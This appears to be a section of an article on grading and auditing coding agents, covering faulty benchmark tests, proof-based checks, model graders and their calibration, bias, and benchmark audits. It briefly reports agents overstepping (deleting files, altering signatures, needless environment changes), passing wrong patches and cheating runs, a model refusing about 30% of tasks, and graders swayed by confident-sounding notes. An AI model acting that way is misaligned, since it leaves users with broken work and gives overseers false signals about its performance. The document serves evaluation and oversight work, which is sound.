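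### When tests are too strict

Some of the rejected patches may be correct. The model that writes the new tests is given the official fix, and every new test must pass on that fix, so the tests can require incidental choices the original developer made. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with new tests that required details of the official fix. They corrected or removed those tests before calculating the 19.78%. With the 53 tasks left out entirely, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15%.

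They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

One of Yu and colleagues' own examples shows how hard it is to decide whether a stricter test is fair. An issue in the web framework Django called for a change to how the software passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it, but they failed a new test with a numeric password. However, the issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and an engineer could reasonably argue that nobody had asked for the software to handle them.

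This problem may be common. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 55 Django patches that had been labelled wrong, mostly by the SWE-ABS tests, and found that for 32 of them the issue may not require the behaviour they were judged on. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found the same fault in some of the original tests. The 19.78% figure is therefore good evidence that the original suites are weak, but a poor estimate of how many patches a fair reviewer would call wrong.

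### Finding and repairing both kinds of error

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for false rejects and false accepts in SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub tasks for training agents. In this kind of training, hidden tests determine which attempts earn a reward, so the agent learns the wrong thing from a faulty test.

They counted a suspected error only after reproducing it by running code. To find false rejects, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every check in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged those that a correct patch might fail. For each flagged check, an agent wrote a *witness*, an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the official fix in the disputed detail. If the tests rejected a witness that the models considered reasonable, the task had a false-reject error. Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had such an error.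 In one of them, the issue asked for a deprecation warning without giving its text, but the test required the exact official wording.

To find false accepts, both models examined 1,854 patches that had passed. A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a *counterexample* confirmed it. The counterexample was a script that produced the same output on the original code and the official fix but a different output on the patch. This avoids much of the ambiguity in PatchDiff's comparisons, because the original code and the official fix behave the same way in the case being tested. However, it detects only regressions and misses patches that fix half the problem. Even so, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong by this rule, and the models couldn't determine whether another 37.3% were correct.

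Language models made all the judgements about what was reasonable, and human checks suggest they found fault slightly too often. Two of the study's authors reviewed 45 flagged checks without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33. Of 15 patches labelled wrong, one author judged 10 to be incorrect and the other 12.

Zhang and colleagues usually repaired false rejects by adding the missing requirement to the task description instead of changing the test, provided that the addition didn't give away the solution. They then audited the task again. This succeeded in only 184 of 588 attempts, and they removed most of the other faulty tasks. In one successful repair, adding a single sentence raised a small model's successes from zero to seven in eight trials.

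To catch false accepts, they turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests across 143 tasks. They kept a test only if the official fix and every patch they hadn't confirmed as wrong passed it. These tests caught only about a quarter of the false accepts in a later sample.

Training on the corrected tasks also worked better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. Averaged over three runs each, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Scores from individual runs overlapped, so the exact gain is uncertain. Adding the new tests, which were written to catch wrong patches that the graders had accepted, made no detectable difference. But the benchmarks used to measure the result also accept wrong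 patches, so they couldn't have shown whether the model was writing fewer of them.

Teams often drop tasks that their agent never solves, assuming those tasks are broken. The study partly supports this assumption, since 74% of the never-solved tasks in the original training set had a test that rejects correct fixes. But 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved also had such a test, and those tasks do more damage, because in this kind of training the model learns only from tasks where some attempts pass and others fail. If the passing attempts are those that happened to match the official wording, the model learns to guess wording.

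### Machine-checked proofs

Graders that run code try a limited number of inputs. A formal proof covers every input allowed by a *specification*, which states in a mathematical language what the code must do. A program checks each step of the proof. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

One task concerns a histogram that the plotting library Matplotlib cuts off at the edge. The specification requires the software to compute a box that contains every point of the plot and touches a point on each side. The second condition is needed because an enormous box would satisfy the first. The proof shows that the fix produces such a box for any list of points.

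The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **The specification matches what people want.** Nobody can prove this, because the original request is in ordinary language.
- **The surrounding code behaves as described.** Proving every function that the fix calls would take too long, so the proof assumes certain facts about them, called *axioms*. Ma and colleagues test the axioms by running the real functions on random and hand-picked inputs.
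- **The proven code is equivalent to the actual patch.** The proof concerns a version of the fix written in the verifier's own language, while the product runs ordinary Python. To check the match, they compare the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

The last two assumptions still require testing, though for a narrower purpose. Ma and colleagues also check their specifications in both of the ways described earlier for tests. The unfixed code must fail the specification, and so must most mutants of the correct fix.

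They then used the benchmark to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. Working without help, it passed the ordinary hidden tests on 85.0% of tasks. The score fell to 58.2% after AI auditors searched for inputs on which its passing patches behaved differently from the official fix. The gap is 26.8% of all 500 tasks, although Ma and colleagues describe it as 26.8% of the passing patches. It is about 32% of those patches. The figure is higher than the one from SWE-ABS partly because a difference from the official fix was enough to fail a patch, so the same weakness affects it more.

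When Ma and colleagues gave Claude a correct specification, the share of tasks on which it passed the hidden tests rose from about 85% to about 95%. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the score to 88.2%. When Claude had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, the score stayed at about 85%.

Ma and colleagues built their specifications with the official fix and the hidden tests in view, but a team with a new bug has neither. When Claude wrote specifications from the issue and the code alone, only 56% passed an audit by other AI systems. The specifications were usually accurate about the functions they described, but 42.5% covered too little of what the issue required. In the login example, Claude might correctly prove that the website refuses an empty password while a separate login route for the mobile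 app still accepts one.

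## Building graders that read the work

A patch can pass every test for the login fault and still be poor work. Suppose that instead of calling the project's `refuse` function, which sends the refusal and writes "auth_blocked" to the security log, the agent duplicates its code in the login function. The server behaves correctly, but the next developer who changes how the project records refusals will edit `refuse` and probably miss the copy. Tests of behaviour won't reveal this, so somebody has to read the patch.

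A *model grader*, a language model that scores work against written criteria, can do that reading. This method is often called LLM-as-a-judge. It suits questions about readability, about how well a patch fits the codebase, and about instructions that leave no trace in the finished software, such as "read the existing tests before changing anything". Its verdicts cost more than a test's and are less repeatable, so it makes sense to use a program wherever one can decide the question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divided the work this way when looking for 11 kinds of overstepping by coding agents. Programs detected seven, including deleted files and altered function signatures. For the other four, a language model read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had read the right files, changed its environment unnecessarily, wasted computing resources or failed to do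 what the user asked.

### A rubric for the login patch

A rubric is the written standard that the grader applies. This one checks only whether the patch reuses `refuse`:

```text
Question: Does the patch refuse logins through the project's existing code?

Material: the task instruction, the patch, and the full text of every file
that the patch changes or imports from.

A grader can check whether a patch reuses existing code to handle refusals. It returns PASS if every refusal that the patch adds or changes goes through an existing function, and FAIL if the patch builds its own refusal or log entry although an existing function does that job. It returns UNKNOWN if the material doesn't show whether such a function exists.

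An example of a PASS is a patch that changes the condition above "return refuse(401)" and leaves that line alone. An example of a FAIL is a patch that adds "return Response(status=401)" and its own logging call, although refuse() already does both.

Before giving a verdict, quote the line of the patch that decides it. For
FAIL, also quote the first line of the existing function and name its file.
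If you can't quote both, answer UNKNOWN.

Don't judge whether the login works, how fast it runs or how the code is
formatted.
```

Each criterion gets its own call to the model, as Anthropic recommends. If a single call scored reuse, naming, comments and formatting together and returned 6 out of 10, the team couldn't tell what to fix, and an expert would struggle to judge whether 6 was right. Separate calls cost more, and their errors add up. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of good patches on each of five criteria, and the errors are independent, about 23% of good patches will fail at least one criterion. A team that uses these verdicts to block patches should keep its list of criteria short.

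Anthropic also advises letting the grader answer "unknown". A grader that sees only the changed lines can't detect that `refuse` exists, and if it must choose between pass and fail, its verdict will be a guess. A person should read the patches graded "unknown", and the team should count them separately, because a large number probably means the grader needs access to more files.

The quotations make the verdict easier to check. A program can confirm that the quoted lines appear in the patch and the codebase, and discard the verdict if they don't. This catches invented evidence, although a genuine quotation may still not support the verdict.

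### Models that find faults in correct code

The rubric includes its last instruction because models often reject correct code for reasons unrelated to the requirement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct solution with a faulty one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks. They asked five models whether each solution met its written requirement, without running any tests. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a corrected version whenever the answer was no.

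On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python functions, the models wrongly rejected these shares of the correct solutions:

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

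Asking for an explanation had mixed effects, though it lowered Mistral's false rejects on all three benchmarks. When the prompt also asked for a fix, every model rejected more correct code than it did with the plain question, on every benchmark. Most models also accepted less faulty code, but this didn't make up for the additional false rejects. On HumanEval, GPT-4o went from accepting four faulty solutions to accepting none, while its false rejects rose from 43 to 120.

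Reasoning may still help a grader. Both of the longer prompts required the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to influence it. The login rubric requires the evidence first, an order that Jin and Chen didn't test.

They also sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejects. In 48.2%, the explanation was that the logic was wrong, often without an input on which the code would fail. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that didn't exist, 13.2% cited a supposed error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code should have had "less than or equal to"), and 11.7% relied on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style were rare. Jin and Chen suggest making the grader cite the part of the requirement that the code violates and give a concrete input that breaks it. Software can then run the code on that input, much as Zhang and colleagues confirmed wrong patches with counterexamples.

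The remedy they did test uses the model's proposed fix. When a model rejects a solution, software runs both the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on some extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing or breaks something, the verdict becomes a pass. Averaged over the five models, this cut false rejects on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the correct solutions come from the benchmark and should pass its tests. Running those tests without any model would presumably have given almost no false rejects.

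Some of the false rejects may also have been fair, because a benchmark's official solution can reflect only one of several reasonable readings of a short description, as Jin and Chen acknowledge. Most of the models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The effect of asking for a fix is still worth checking on any model, because teams often want one grader to judge a patch and explain how to improve it.

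Even when a model correctly rejected faulty code, its explanation was an unreliable guide to fixing it. GPT-4o graded the explanations and judged that more than 90% described the visible symptom correctly, but only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark, named the right kind of mistake. An agent that receives such an explanation may change the wrong thing.

### What surrounds the code

A model grader also reads any text that comes with the patch, and that text can change its verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested twelve possible sources of bias on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming problems. Each pair had one correct answer and one wrong one, and the model had to choose the better. One possible source was the order of the answers. For the others, Zhao and colleagues left the code unchanged and added a short note describing the first answer as,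 for example, longer, popular with developers or the work of a well-known model.

The study's most extreme results came from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open-weight model. Given two solutions to a problem and no other information about them, it chose the correct one 61% of the time when that solution came first and 44% when it came second. After a note was added that the first answer "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and the second was hesitant, the model chose the first answer 93% of the time when it was correct and 92% of the time when it was wrong, so correctness had almost no effect on its choice.

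This model was a poor judge to begin with, choosing correctly only 53% of the time when averaged over both orders. Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model, chose correctly about 71% of the time. A note calling the first answer a refined revision raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 9 points when that answer was correct and lowered it by 10 when it was wrong. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but a test that always put the correct answer first would have shown only the gain. However, Qwen3-4B's accuracy figures cover only the 44% of cases in which it gave a usable verdict.

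Zhao and colleagues also report large effects for an unspecified GPT model, but those figures need explaining before anyone relies on them. In every column of the results, GPT's accuracy equals Qwen3-4B's plus a constant, to two decimal places. The constant is 12.48 points for choosing between solutions, 8.50 for repairs and 19.03 for tests. The only exceptions are figures that would have exceeded 97.50, which are all reported as exactly 97.50. Two models measured separately wouldn't differ by the same amount under every note. The study is therefore good evidence about two small models, but it doesn't establish how far large commercial models share the problem.

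They also gave each model the same comparison twice. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B made the same choice both times in 59% of comparisons, against 50% expected from random choices. With the note about tone, that rose to 86%, but the model chose correctly only about half the time. A grader can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, so a team that only checks whether verdicts repeat could mistake a fixed bias for reliability.

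A patch usually arrives with a description that the agent wrote, which may well sound confident and could sway the grader. It's safer to withhold the description unless the criterion concerns it. A team can also add a sentence such as "A senior engineer has approved this change" to some patches it knows are bad, and see whether any verdicts change. A grader that compares two patches may favour one because of its position, so it should see them in both orders, and a person should look at the pairs where its choice depends on the order.

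### Calibrating the grader against experts

However carefully a team words its rubric, it has to compare the verdicts with those of people who know the codebase. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, offer a ready-made set of instructions for this process, which they call calibration. For the login rubric it might go as follows:

1. The team collects 200 patches from similar tasks, including plenty of bad ones. If only 5% of patches duplicate existing code, a random 200 would contain about ten failures, so the team searches for more. It shouldn't use the grader to find them, because that would leave out the failures that the grader misses.
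2. Experts label each patch pass or fail without seeing the grader's verdict. Two experts label some of the same patches independently, to check that the criterion is clear enough for people to agree on.
3. The team divides the patches at random. It might use 20 as a source of examples for the prompt, 80 for tuning and 100 for the final measurement.
4. It runs the grader on the 80, reads every disagreement with the experts and rewords the rubric.
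5. When the wording is final, it runs the grader on the remaining 100 and counts the errors.

Suppose the last step gives this result:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 57 | 16 |
| Grader fails | 3 | 24 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good patches that the grader passes, here 57 out of 60, or 0.95. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of bad patches that it fails, here 24 out of 40, or 0.60. The grader therefore rejects 5% of good patches and accepts 40% of bad ones. That false-accept rate is high, but Mistral Small reached it on one of Jin and Chen's benchmarks. Deliberately collecting bad patches doesn't distort either rate, because each is calculated from only good patches or only bad ones.

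If the team rewords the rubric after seeing these results, the 100 patches become tuning data, and the team needs new patches to measure the error rates again.

### When high agreement means little

The grader in this example agrees with the experts on 81 patches out of 100, which sounds much better than catching 60% of the bad ones. Overall agreement is even more misleading when failures are rare, as Do and colleagues' results illustrate. Three annotators with experience in AI research labelled 200 agent runs, and the majority vote counted as correct. The best of the three models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, compared with them as follows:

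| Question about the run | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Did it do what the user asked? | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Did it change its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Did it waste resources? | 93.5% | −0.02 |

A kappa near zero means the model matched the annotators no better than chance. Do and colleagues note that kappa drops sharply when almost every run is free of violations, and they describe the model's agreement with people on the last two questions as strong. But with 200 runs and few violations, those values are possible only if the model and the annotators' majority never flagged the same run on either question. A grader that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators slightly more often.

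The sample contained too few violations to show whether the model can recognise one, so nobody has validated its verdicts on those two questions. Do and colleagues use the same model to report that one combination of agent and model needlessly changed its environment in 53% of runs on one group of tasks, so that figure is doubtful too.

The annotators and the model may have disagreed partly because they applied different standards. The annotators were told not to flag ambiguous cases of wasted resources, while the model's prompt had no such rule and listed excessive computing "relative to task complexity" as an example. For the question about files, the model received an exact list of files and a definition of what counted as reading one. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each agreed with the annotators on 85% of runs but had kappas of 0.08 and −0.01, which means their agreement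 was close to what chance would produce. A team that switches its grader to another model therefore has to calibrate it again, even if the rubric stays the same.

Agreement was weak on whether the agent did what the user asked. Do and colleagues attribute this to long transcripts, in which the model has to follow every action from start to finish. If they are right, giving the grader the final patch and only the relevant parts of the transcript may help, though they didn't test this.

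### Correcting the pass rate

Once a team knows the two rates, it can correct the grader's overall pass rate. Let $q$ be the share of patches that experts would pass, and $r$ the share that the grader passes. The grader's passes consist of good patches that it accepts correctly and bad patches that it accepts by mistake:

$$r = q \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-q)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with $q$ gives

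$$r = q\,(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1) + 1 - \text{TNR}$$

and solving for $q$ gives the corrected pass rate:

$$q = \frac{r+\text{TNR}-1}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the login grader passes 80% of an agent's patches. With a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60, the corrected rate is

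$$q = \frac{0.80+0.60-1}{0.95+0.60-1} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

so experts would pass about 73%. To check this, imagine 1,000 patches, of which 727 are good. The grader passes 95% of those, or 691, and 40% of the 273 bad ones, or 109, which makes 800.

The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify the 109 bad patches. It helps a team scoring an agent, but not one deciding whether to merge a particular patch.

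Correcting for the grader's errors also makes differences between versions larger. If a new version of the agent raises the observed pass rate by 5 points, the corrected rate rises by about 9 (5 divided by 0.55). The random error grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't make a small improvement easier to detect. The comparison is fair only if the grader's error rates are the same for both versions.

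### What breaks the correction

**Too few labels.** The example's TNR of 0.60 was measured on only 40 bad patches. Its 95% Wilson interval is about 0.45 to 0.74, which gives corrected pass rates from 62% to 78%. If the team had found only ten bad patches and the grader had caught six, the plausible range would be 43% to 81%. The real ranges are wider, because these ignore uncertainty in the TPR and the observed pass rate. Labelling more good patches does little to narrow them, because most of the uncertainty comes from the bad ones.

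**A new kind of work.** The formula still works if the agent produces more bad patches of the same kind, because the TPR and TNR stay the same, but it fails if the bad patches become harder to recognise. Suppose the team adopts a new coding model that no longer copies `refuse` outright but spreads the same steps over several small functions, and the grader's TNR falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If the observed pass rate is still 80%, the team will still calculate a true pass rate of 73%, when it is actually 57%. Moving the grader to another programming language or another team's codebase carries the same risk.

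When a grader performs close to chance, its TPR and TNR add up to about 1, so the correction formula divides by a number close to zero and small errors in the rates produce large changes in the result. Correction can't make such a grader's results reliable, so the team has to rewrite the rubric or go back to human readers.

The correction sometimes gives an impossible result. The grader in the example should pass at least 40% of patches even if every one is bad, so an observed pass rate of 35% gives a corrected rate below zero. A small shortfall could be chance, but a large one means that the measured error rates no longer apply to the patches being graded.

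### Criteria drift

People's standards change as they grade, although calibration treats the experts' labels as fixed. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used a prototype tool to build model graders. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but grading showed them what their criteria should be. As they saw more outputs, they added criteria and reinterpreted existing ones, which Shankar and colleagues called *criteria drift*. The study was small and used models that are now old, but better models probably won't remove the effect, because it occurs in the people doing the grading.

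The way an expert applies the login rubric could easily drift. Suppose she sees a patch that adds a function named `refuse_blank_password`, whose only line calls `refuse(401)`. The refusal goes through existing code, so she passes it. By the fourth such patch, she has decided that these wrappers clutter the codebase, and she starts to fail them. Her first 60 labels follow a different standard from her later ones. If the grader passes every wrapper, as the rubric requires, it will seem to make mistakes on the later patches, and the team may try to fix its prompt even though the grader applied the rubric correctly.

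Some of this drift is the expert learning what she wants, so the team shouldn't try to prevent it. It makes sense to have experts grade a first batch of perhaps 30 patches before anyone writes the final rubric, so that much of the change happens early. When the standard changes later, the team should write down the new rule, relabel the earlier patches it affects and measure both error rates again. Here, that means searching the labelled patches for wrappers and adding one to the rubric as a failing example.

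Labels can also go out of date even when nobody has changed their mind. If the project replaces `refuse` with a new function, a patch that followed good practice in March may deserve to fail in October. A team can catch this by having an expert label a few recent patches every month without seeing the grader's verdicts, and a larger batch whenever the coding model, the grader's model or the project's conventions change. The monthly sample should include some patches that the grader passed, because experts who see only the ones it failed will miss its false accepts.

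## Finding out why a score is wrong

A team that no longer steps through the login code still has to debug, but more of its debugging is now of the evaluation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 agent runs needed to measure a new model should in theory take about a day. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks because METR has to set up the model and its scaffold, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, fix tasks, and have several people check any runs that may have cheated.

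### A triage procedure

When a trial fails, the fault may lie with the agent, the task statement, the grader or the environment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming the agent. Otherwise, a team may rewrite the agent's prompt to satisfy a faulty grader, which can make the agent worse while raising its score.

Suppose the login task's success rate drops from nine trials in ten to four in ten during the week when the team switches to a new model. The new model is the obvious suspect, but the team checks before blaming it:

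1. It reads the transcripts of the six failed trials. In each one the agent has restored the password check and kept the call to `refuse`, so the patch looks right. The only test that fails is the one that looks for an "auth_blocked" event in the security log.
2. It runs the reference solution through the graders ten times. The reference passed when the team wrote the task, but now it fails five times out of ten.
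3. It repeats the trial in two ways. Grading one saved patch ten times gives a mixture of passes and failures, so the verdict varies even when the code doesn't. New trials with the old model fail about as often as those with the new one.
4. It assigns the fault. The server writes log entries in the background, and the test sometimes reads the log before the entry arrives. The team had moved its evaluations to slower machines that week, which exposed the problem. The test should wait for the entry, so the fault lies in the grader.

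If the team had stopped after the first step, it might have gone back to the old model for no reason. These signs usually point to each kind of fault:

| Where the fault lies | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Agent | The patch breaks a requirement that the instruction states. The reference solution passes every time, and other agents solve the task. |
| Task statement | Different agents make the same reasonable choice and fail the same check. Nothing in the instruction mentions what the check requires. |
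| Grader | The reference solution fails, or the unfixed code passes. One patch gets different verdicts. The failure message concerns rounding, wording or a file name. |
| Environment | A package is missing or memory runs out. Unrelated tasks fail at the same time. The failures stop on another machine. |

The signs aren't conclusive. When a reference solution fails, the solution itself may be wrong, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) treats such errors as a separate category. The task and the agent's patch can also both be at fault in the same trial. The checklist in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the failure to the task if most developers working from the same prompt would write solutions that the tests reject, even if the agent's patch was also flawed. Fixing only the patch would leave the task unfair to the next agent.

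When several things have changed, the team has to vary them one at a time. METR (2026) revised its tasks and moved to new evaluation software in the same release, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software, but METR concluded that most of the change in its published estimates came from the new tasks and random variation.

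Language models can do much of the first reading, but people should check their conclusions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used models to look for faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding problems. Engineers checked the 200 flagged tasks and found that the models' complaints were wrong for 45 of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a named person sign any attribution that removes a task or changes a reported result, and warns that combining several automated readers doesn't by itself make their verdict reliable.

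### Scores that changed when someone looked

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025 its maintainers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 42% of the tasks, and soon afterwards its score rose to 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to fixing rigid grading and other faults and to using a less constrained scaffold. The maintainers' account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports the effects separately. Replacing their standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, about two-thirds of the total gain. Correcting the grades on eight tasks and removing a ninth raised it to 95%.

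The grading fault came from how the maintainers set the range of accepted answers. They had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run. The width of that range depends on how much the three results differ. When all three were identical, the range shrank to a single value, and the grader rejected answers for tiny differences such as rounding. In Anthropic's example, 96.12 failed because the grader expected 96.124991. The ninth task was broken because its code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

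The original 42% may have been a fair measure of Opus 4.5 inside CORE-Agent, but it was a poor guide to the model's performance elsewhere. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and almost 10 points less in Claude Code, so changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of the two models. The maintainers don't know why, but they suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models may hinder stronger ones.

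The final 95% isn't directly comparable with other models' scores either, because the maintainers regraded Opus 4.5's answers by hand, and older models had presumably lost some marks to the same faults. The faults were hard to see when the benchmark was new and the best agent scored around 20%, because if no agent can solve a task, there are no correct answers for the grader to reject.

Anthropic also describes a fault in several of METR's tasks. Agents were told to optimise until they reached a stated score, but the grader only passed scores above it. If the target was 90%, an agent that stopped at 90% failed, while one that ignored the target and kept going could pass. Models such as Claude lost marks for following the instructions. Running a reference solution wouldn't necessarily reveal this, since a reference that scored 94% would pass, but anyone reading the transcript would see the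 agent reach the target and stop.

Faults in the evaluator can also make a model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic's Applied AI team. He tested two models on data analysis, and the newer one seemed to win by nine points. Before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers, he compared the models' transcripts. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns. The clauses happened to avoid a defect in the harness, and much of the gain disappeared once he fixed it. Arize, which sells evaluation software, doesn't name the models or describe the defect, but a harness that crashed on large query results would produce this pattern.

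Triage usually starts with a surprising failure, but here the suspicious result was a welcome gain. Repeating the trials wouldn't have helped, because the newer model would have kept adding LIMIT clauses and scoring higher. Arize suggests asking which tasks' results changed, where the two transcripts diverged, and whether the grader treated both runs consistently.

Even when the agent is responsible for a failure, the score doesn't show what kind of failure it was. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused about 30% of the tasks through the tool for submitting answers. Those refusals would look like a lack of ability if they were scored as ordinary failures.

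It helps to read some transcripts before the full run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a major bug in a scaffold for TAU-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, only after finishing the evaluation, and had to drop the scaffold from its analysis.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI has audited two of the best-known coding benchmarks and found many faults in both. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the first audit. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark's 500 tasks and selected the 138 that o3 didn't consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

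A review of 138 tasks found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't specify. One task asked for the code-checking tool Pylint to read Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed before any test could run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task didn't describe. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

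The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI examined because o3 often failed them. Tests that reject correct work cause failures, so this group probably has a higher share of faulty tests than the whole benchmark. The 82 or so faulty tasks are about 16% of all 500, but the full share could be higher because OpenAI didn't examine the other 362.

OpenAI also noticed that a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One Django task required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so its training data probably included information about the real fix. If an agent meets a requirement that it couldn't have worked out from the task, the pass is as suspect as an unexpected failure.

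In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. By July it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

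The closer review covered only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445. The engineers' results are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. "Not broken" wasn't the most common human label for any flagged task. This may mean that the filter was very accurate, or that people who see only suspicious tasks tend to find something wrong with them. Including some unflagged tasks would have tested both possibilities.

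Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or discarded 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. That is twice OpenAI's estimate, but they counted almost any change specific to a task. For 223 tasks, the only such change was to the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests. Many of those tasks may never have produced a wrong verdict. Another 141 had tests that required something the instruction didn't state. In one, the instruction led two agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app", while the test required "Sample".

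Many of the faults fixed in the grading software were ordinary bugs. One program started up to 128 parallel processes to run a small test file, then crashed and reported that no tests had run. Another lost track of failed tests in 47 tasks. In some runs, leftover compiled files made the grader test the original code instead of the agent's patch.

After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. This suggests that faults in the benchmark caused most of its earlier failures, but the selection of tasks may have favoured Opus 5. One of the audits looked for faults by examining failed runs from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so faults that affect only other models were less likely to be found, although engineers also did a final review of the whole set.

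### Why passes need auditing too

False accepts show up as passes, so a team that reads only the failures can find only false rejects, and every correction it makes raises the score.

Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 trials, or 80%. The team reads a random 40 of the 100 failures and finds that 10 were correct patches. It estimates that 25 of the 100 failures were false rejects, which raises the pass rate to 85%. It then reads 60 random passes and finds 6 wrong patches, which suggests about 40 false accepts among the 400 passes. The corrected rate is now 77% (400 − 40 + 25 = 385 out of 500), so reading only the failures would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The sample of passes is small, and the 95% Wilson interval for the share of wrong patches runs from about 5% to 20%, but a rough estimate is better than assuming that every pass was correct.

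In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited only passes. They collected 8,862 trials by recent models on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They judged 1,545 (34.4%) of the 4,487 passing trials to be wrong, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The audit left any false rejects uncorrected, so it could only lower the score, the opposite bias from an audit of failures. The true rate may therefore be higher than 33.2%.

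In their method, an agent splits the task's instructions into requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution. A second agent then checks whether the instructions require that behaviour, without treating the reference solution as evidence that they do. SWE-ABS also generated stronger tests, but it did so once per task instead of looking for faults in each patch.

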